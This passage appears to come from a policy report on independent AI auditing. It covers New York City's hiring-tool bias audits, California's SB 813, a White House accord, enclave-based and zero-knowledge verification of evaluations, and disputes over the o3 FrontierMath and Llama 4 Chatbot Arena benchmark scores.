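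Cost is a reasonable objection to all these plans. The assigned audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, although the old reports often lacked some of the measurements. Repeating 20 per cent of the tests would add about a fifth to the cost of testing, if a repeat costs as much as the original, and running the fund would also cost money. The expense may be small for the largest developers, but it could be a reason to exempt tools that do little harm.

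A company might also object that the administrator would assign it an incompetent assessor. Commenters told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that too few people were qualified to evaluate AI (*Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, 2024). An honest assessor who doesn't know how to find a fault also has a low d. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore approve assessors only for particular kinds of work, so that an expert on classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess a system's hacking abilities. But they acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet.

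They also propose regular reviews of the assessors' work, including some chosen at random. These reviews would be weaker than Gujarat's back-checks if reviewers only read the assessor's files, because an assessor can write a convincing account of a test that never happened. Reviewers would need to repeat some of the tests to catch this.

Another suggestion from Kalkar and colleagues is closer to GAO's covert test. Forensic laboratories sometimes use simulated cases to check their staff's skill, and Kalkar and colleagues propose mixing such cases into AI assessors' routine work without telling them which ones are simulated. An administrator could, for example, plant a fault in a hiring tool and count how many assessors found and reported it. This would measure d directly, even without an agreed method for testing AI, because the administrator would already know about the fault. The difficult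 part would be making the planted faults realistic enough that success in finding them predicted success with real ones.

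## Laws and pledges that call for an independent audit: New York City, California and the White House accord

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully under rules that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing and paying them. American rules on AI audits have mostly let companies choose and pay their own auditors. New York City requires an outside audit of some hiring tools. California plans to approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, and six large AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by the end of 2026.

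### New York City's bias audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A vendor may commission the audit and share it with customers, but the employer remains responsible.

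The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defines an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. People who helped develop, distribute or use the tool don't qualify. Neither does anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the rules let the employer or vendor choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

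The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool scored or selected real applicants. An employer can rely on pooled data from several employers if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Records of real applicants are a better guide than test data to how the tool behaves in use, but they come from the companies under audit, and the law gives the auditor no power to demand them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

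The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. It must also give the number of applicants whose sex or race the auditor didn't know.

### The impact ratio

The main result is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

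impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. Since 1978, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio under 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule known as the four-fifths guideline. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although rejected applicants could still sue under anti-discrimination laws.

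The impact ratio is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the true selection rate is 30 per cent for everyone, and one group has 50 applicants. Compared with a large group selected at 30 per cent, the small group will have an impact ratio below 0.80 about 14 per cent of the time by chance. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This helps somewhat, but in an audit of 1,000 applicants a group of 50 is 5 per cent of the data, well above that limit.

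Some tools score every applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the top candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 265 of the men and 235 of the women score above the median. The rates are 53 and 47 per cent, so an auditor following the rules would publish an impact ratio of 0.89. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 65 men and 35 women, the selection rates are 13 and 7 per cent and the ratio is 0.54.

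### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers published what the law requires. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used screening software. Others may have used it and decided that the law didn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the tool's score and the applicant's experience equal weight doesn't need an audit, but nobody outside the company can see how much weight the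 recruiters actually give the score.

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If 10 per cent did, about 39 needed an audit and 46 per cent of them published one. If half did, the rate was only 9 per cent. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". As with identical governance records, an outsider cannot tell the compliant from the non-compliant, here because an employer with no published audit may have broken the law or may not have needed one.

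Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been that good, but the public may also never see audits with bad results, because an employer that gets one can stop using the tool, or give its score less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

The city could reduce this problem by requiring every employer that uses screening software to publish a short explanation of why the law does or doesn't cover it. Some explanations would be false, but investigators would have a specific claim to check and could punish a lie.

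### What state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline, and three quarters of their calls never reached the department.

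Better call handling would help only a little, because most applicants don't know that software screened them. The notice is supposed to tell them, so an employer that illegally fails to post it also makes a complaint less likely.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, though these were only possible violations, for the reason Wright and colleagues give. The comparison is still more informative than the students' search because two sets of officials examined the same employers under the same law.

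If all 17 were real violations, the department's chance of detecting one was about 6 per cent. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using a tool without an audit for 250 working days could therefore cost about $374,000. At a 6 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $22,000 for a company that the department reviewed and close to zero for one it never reviewed.

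### California's Senate Bill 813

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

The signed text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and approval criteria for auditors. The agency must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Auditors seeking approval will then submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must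 also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as misrepresentations in an audit report.

California's law sets a deadline of January 2028 for only the requirements, criteria and procedures, and sets no date for the first approval. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) instead reports that the state must certify these organisations by that deadline.

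It also doesn't require any company to have an audit. AB 1405 regulates auditors through a state registry due by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out "covered" audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could meet that definition by examining procedures and documents, without testing the AI.

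Under SB 813, the company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor still has the usual incentive to keep the client happy. An auditor can also depend on the company for things other than fees. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

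Earlier versions of the bill were much stronger, but more dangerous in one respect. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the changes, shows that an early version had private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Such a presumption would encourage developers to get certified, but it would also make a certificate from a lenient body very valuable. Under the signed law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

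Later versions of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. In August, the legislature removed the commission and the instructions for the state to write minimum standards. In November, a state report recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom has also ordered agencies to speed up work on the two September laws. The report's recommendations would need new legislation. Until it passes, a California developer can lawfully decline any audit that SB 813 makes possible.

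### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

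1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

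The structure is sensible, and companies already use a similar one for their finances. An outside auditor who finds a problem can report it to directors who don't run the safety team. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly.

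The original accord had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

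The order of these deadlines is odd, because each company can hire its auditor a month before the audit standards are due. This could help if the auditor pushes for demanding standards, but an auditor that helps write the standards and then judges the company against them is partly checking its own work. The company ultimately writes the standards, so it can set them at a level it expects to meet.

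The most common criticism is that the accord doesn't define independence. Desai points out that it leaves open who may carry out an assessment and how assessors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might let an experienced team attack its model for three months, while the other might pay the consultants who designed its controls to confirm that those controls exist. Desai would require assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have someone else review the quality of their work.

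Desai sells such audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms. The same is probably true of the auditor writing for Federal News Network, whose *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. This is the used-car problem again, with auditors as the sellers. Their interest is a reason to be sceptical of the remedies they propose, such as accreditation, but the gap they describe is real. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, similarly points out that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

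### Should standards come first?

The software industry's main argument against California's law was that it came too early. In a letter opposing SB 813, BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the human-resources software company Workday, wrote that the legislature hadn't yet decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should examine. If the state approved auditors before good methods existed, it could give official standing to bad ones. A developer that operates in many places would also prefer one international standard to a separate regime in each state. (OpenAI itself supported both California laws, despite its trade group's opposition.)

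Good evidence supports part of this argument. CDT describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on the key risks. New York's law is an example of a rule that fixed a method early. It requires auditors to report the share of each group that scores above the median, even when the employer interviews only the top tenth.

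But the argument applies much better to methods of measurement than to the auditor's independence. A state can ban auditors from reviewing controls they designed, or require them to disclose who pays them, before it knows the best test for dangerous capabilities. Waiting also has drawbacks, as the delay to Europe's rules for high-risk AI shows. SB 813 is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the agency more than a year to develop criteria and requires it to revise them regularly and align them with existing standards where practicable.

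BSA also objects that the law sets few firm qualifications. It doesn't require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This is a fair criticism, although it is in some tension with the complaint that the state is acting too soon. BSA would prefer companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which can be useful but is still self-assessment.

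### Other states and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. A law signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) published a discussion draft in June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, licensed organisations would audit whether developers comply with the act and assess whether their safety measures are adequate. Measures would be adequate if they ensure that a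 model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, taking into account the probability and size of both. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own policy, but there is no established way to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development, so it could displace the Illinois audits.

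### Five points of comparison

The New York, California and White House designs are easiest to compare on the points that mattered in Gujarat and in the Delve affair.

| | Local Law 144 | SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The employer or vendor | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Who pays? | Usually the employer or vendor | The company may pay, but not according to the result | Not specified |
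| What access is guaranteed? | None | None | None specified |
| What must be published? | A summary with selection rates and impact ratios | The criteria for approving auditors, but no audit results | Nothing specified; the auditor reports to a board committee |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing under this law | Nothing automatic, though the audit may matter in court | The company should fix the problem, under the committee's oversight |

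None of the three schemes assigns auditors or has anyone repeat the auditors' tests. SB 813 comes closest to supervising auditors, because California will be able to withdraw its approval of them. However, the annual report required of each approved organisation covers its methods, governance and funding, not its audit results, so it is unlikely to reveal that a test never took place.

Auditors' lack of access to evidence is a serious weakness in the New York City, California and White House measures. An EU notified body that can't get the evidence it needs can keep a system off the market. An auditor under the White House accord can also refuse to sign, but under the accord the developer loses only a favourable report, and may be able to get one from someone else.

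New York's design is strongest on publication. Because the summaries are public and contain numbers, anyone can recalculate the ratios or compare many employers that use the same tool. The leaked Delve reports were so revealing because they allowed the same kind of comparison. The accord's auditors report to the company's board instead, which may let them describe security weaknesses more frankly, but customers and the public will learn only what the company decides to release.

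Whether a company looks for problems also depends on the consequences of finding them. A New York employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine that the city has seldom been able to impose. A cautious lawyer might well advise the second employer to keep publishing nothing, or to give the tool's score slightly less weight and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

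## Evaluations signed by hardware

The New York, California and White House schemes don't guarantee auditors any access to evidence. Developers have an understandable reason to withhold it, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. Questions that a developer sees may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, and later scores would then mean little.

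On some processors, the developer and the evaluator can each send encrypted material to a protected area of the chip, which runs the test and signs the result with a key that neither of them holds. Hardware attestation is a statement of which software ran on a chip, signed with a key held inside that chip. (Accountants use "attestation" in a different sense.) It can help show whether somebody ran the stated test on the stated model and data, which a program cannot determine from a governance record alone.

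### From the chip's key to a signed score

The protected area is known as an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe similar ways to evaluate a model inside one. Combined, the procedure is:

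1. The manufacturer burns a secret number into the chip. The chip derives a private key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of keys for the session.
3. The verifier, who may be the developer or the evaluator, sends a nonce, a random number used only once.
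4. The chip signs a report that contains the software's hashes, the session's public key and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the hashes against those of software it trusts. The nonce stops a cheat from replaying an old report after changing the software.
6. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
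7. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test. The chip signs a final report that links those hashes to the score.

A software hash is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know which software produced it. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program with an identical hash. Then even one honest person who compiles the code and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

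The signature also protects only what the report contains. In Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode, the final report includes the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although their text makes clear that it should. A real system with this omission would let anyone attach a better score to a validly signed report.

### What the prototype ran

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a graphics chip. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, articles to summarise, and messages that might provoke a toxic reply.

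| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave took about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the graphics chip, and cost 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that had no enclave. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a graphics chip, since the enclave itself reduced the speed by only 10 per cent. The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine.

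The enclave also had little effect on accuracy. A difference of 1.2 points on 500 questions could easily be chance, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the compression and the length of text the model could handle.

An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and rely on the compressed model's audit. But the two versions differed by 7.5 points on the multiple-choice questions, so one version's score is only a rough estimate of the other's.

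### A commercial model on a secret test

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts.

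AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, then decrypted and judged the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute protected nothing secret, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and questions from a public dataset. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

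In theory, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the secrecy. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this in several ways. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because each build uses a private signing key. They also could not inspect all the code that ran the model.

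Trask and colleagues have a partial solution for secret code. The developer redacts the secret parts, and a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But adapting all of Gemini's code to this rule would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it. AVERI still had to trust Google, the company it was testing, because Google owned the model, the data centre and the verification service. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts.

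The same method can protect other kinds of test data. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that evaluates medical AI on patients' records without exposing the records or the model's code.

### The cost on graphics chips

Graphics chips with built-in protection have removed most of the prototype's slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, protection reduced the output of language models by about 1 to 3 per cent. With some standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. Training on all eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they assumed the chips were secure.

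*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) gives less favourable results for an older chip, with delays 21 to 30 per cent longer. A customer waiting for a chatbot might notice this, but an evaluator can usually tolerate it, since a ten-hour test would take 13 hours at worst. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle in their pilot was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

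### What a valid signature proves

If the chip and its software are sound, the final report proves that a specific program, run on a specific model and test set, produced the reported output. This is an improvement on a governance record, in which a company whose hiring tool is right 88 per cent of the time could type in 97 per cent. To get the higher figure signed, the company would have to break the enclave or change the program, the model or the test set, and changing any of those three would alter a hash.

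But a company that chooses its own test can still cheat. If it discarded enough of the applications the tool got wrong as "unreadable" before sending the test to the enclave, as in the earlier example, the chip would correctly sign a score of 97 per cent. The hash would identify the shortened test but wouldn't reveal what was missing.

Someone without a stake in the result therefore has to choose the test or at least inspect it. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. Even an honest test may not suit its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proof of a score below some limit on a risk evaluation does not show that the limit addresses the risk.

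The signature also doesn't show that the labels in the test are true. If the company has marked unsuitable candidates as suitable, the chip will accurately count how often the tool's output matches the wrong labels. A signature doesn't show that data from cameras and other sensors is true either, as Nikon discovered in 2025.

### Nikon's valid signature on a false photograph

In August 2025, Nikon added an authenticity service to its Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and others who need highly trustworthy pictures. The camera signed each photograph under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode and eventually got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

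The signature on the pug image was valid. Horshack didn't need to steal the camera's key, because the camera itself signed an image that its sensor had not captured. Similarly, a chip that evaluates a hiring tool could sign a correct calculation based on made-up job applications.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far. Honest photographers therefore lost their proof of authenticity too. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. PetaPixel also reports that common checking tools didn't look for withdrawn certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug. Anyone who relies on an attested AI evaluation needs to check that the chip's certificate is still valid.

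### Logging every run and checking the deployed model

A developer could also run several attested evaluations, each with a valid signature, and publish only the best result. A public log of every run would make this harder. Schnabl and colleagues publish the score in such a log after the test, but their security analysis excludes attackers who block messages. Whoever controls the enclave's connection to the log might therefore be able to suppress a bad score.

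The enclave could register the hashes of the model and the test in the log and wait for a receipt before it starts the test. An entry without a score would then reveal an unfinished or suppressed run. The cause could be innocent, such as a power cut, but the developer would have to explain it.

Even this log would include only runs in enclaves that use it. If the test is public, the developer can run it on its own computers first and register a run only once it expects to pass. An evaluator who keeps the questions secret and sends them only to logged enclaves can largely prevent this.

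Attestation can also help a customer check whether the system in use is the one the evaluator tested. Schnabl and colleagues would run the customer's service in an enclave too. The enclave's software gets the signed audit report from the log, hashes the model that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result.

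For a hiring tool, the hash would have to cover more than the model. The vendor could keep the same weights but raise the score an applicant needs for an interview, which might change the ratio of women to men who get one. The instructions to the model and any filters on its answers can matter too. A strict check would require a new audit after every update, because even a harmless correction changes the hash.

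Some companies already use attestation in AI services. Google Cloud says it hosts Apple's Private Cloud Compute on protected Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple uses the protection for its customers' privacy, but a company could use the same kind of hardware to link a service to an audit.

### Trusting the manufacturer and the machine's holder

Enclaves don't remove the need for trust. If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a false report can look genuine. Some of the software closest to the hardware is secret, so users have to rely on the manufacturer's account of it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds that attestation identifies the running software but does not show that it is free of flaws or backdoors.

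Researchers with physical access have also defeated some protected processors. A vendor that keeps the machine in its own office has that access and a reason to cheat, so a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result would be safer. The manufacturer also has to fix flaws and help verifiers recognise chips that are out of date.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the score more believable but the model and the test less safe, because either can leak from any one of the chips.

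### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that its model gave a certain answer without revealing the weights or requiring the verifier to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer to this prompt. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation. If the cryptography is sound, a developer that used a different model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

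The main drawback is that the proofs are slow to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for its own system. At those rates, proving a 100,000-token evaluation of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 27 hours with zkLLM and 26 to 40 minutes with Sable. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics chip, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. Another recent system, FlashProve, hides the weights and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model actually uses.

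Proving a model run is still slow without a graphics chip. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took nearly nine minutes to prove a run of only 16 tokens on the largest version of GPT-2 it tested, using 32 processor threads.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a faster method that checks one path through the model's calculations instead of all of them. The developer commits to the calculations in about 6 milliseconds, and the verifier needs about 12 milliseconds to check a path. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. A single check could miss an error elsewhere in the model, so this method is better suited to repeated spot checks.

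Like an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't rule out an unsuitable test, wrong labels, or other results that the developer has hidden. A developer that computes the proof itself also has to see the questions, so an enclave is currently more practical for secret tests.

### Chips that certify training and evaluation

Several proposals would have AI chips certify much more than a single test. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would report how much computing power, which data and which techniques a developer used to train a model. Outside auditors could also use these chips to evaluate a model without access to its weights.

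Baker and colleagues consider how countries could use such reports to verify an agreement on AI. Chips could record traces of their work, and inspectors could confidentially check whether the traces match what the developer declared. This would help with declared training runs, but inspectors would also have to account for all the work in known data centres and look for hidden ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates workload attestation, which could include proof that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation, as still needing research and development before governments could rely on it. One reason it gives, that protection does not work across several graphics chips, is out of date, since Asad and Grunseid used eight. But they tested only one machine, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips across many machines.

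Zero-knowledge proofs of training are also at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. At the rates it reports, committing to the weights of the largest model would take roughly half an hour. Proving the operations the paper covers took just over two minutes for that model on a sample of 512 tokens. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so a proof for one such sample is a spot check of the training.

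How secure the chips need to be depends on who might attack them. A vendor of hiring tools probably can't break into a chip in someone else's data centre. A government that breaks a treaty might control the data centre, employ expert attackers and influence a chip manufacturer. O'Gara and colleagues therefore list resistance to physical tampering among the main open problems, along with privacy and the time needed to deploy new chips.

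Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around the chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress. They also discuss separate devices that would monitor the data passing between chips or the power they use. Some of these could work with existing chips, but they have their own unsolved problems. Programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers could start much sooner because they need no new technology, although their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

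## Benchmark scores measured again by outsiders

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI models. A chip's signature can tie a benchmark score to a particular model and test, but outsiders can also check the score by running the test again. Two developers had publicised benchmark scores that didn't describe the models they released in 2025.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch found that the model solved about 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

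Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard errors of their scores were about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The difference between the scores was four times its standard error of about 3.7 points.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several innocent explanations for the lower score. Epoch pointed out that the two sets of problems differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version "is a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

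The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap if Epoch's 290 included the earlier 180. A model that solved 45 of the 180 would have solved at least 45 of the 290, or 15.5 per cent. The change of model probably mattered more. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for the model it had in December, but it was a poor guide to the performance of the one customers could use in April.

### Meta's Llama 4 and the best of many variants

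Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The version it entered on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, was experimental and tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Meta labelled the entry as experimental, but anyone who looked only at the ranking could easily have missed the label.

Visitors to the Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

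Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Developers could see how their variants scored and did not have to publish the worse results. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

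LMArena, which operates the Arena, rejected much of the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them, as far as capacity allowed. LMArena helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena also says it has always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry.

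The main statistical dispute is about how much a developer gains by choosing its highest-scoring variant. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each one's measured score is its true score plus a random error, and the highest of 27 such errors is on average about two standard errors above zero. One model in LMArena's reply scored 1,069, plus or minus 27 points, which implies a standard error of about 14. The highest-scoring of the 27 variants would then score about 28 points above its true score. That would imply a 54 per cent win rate against the others, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

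LMArena estimates a smaller effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible because random error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena is also right that the bias fades after release, since new voters have no reason to favour a variant that was just lucky. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

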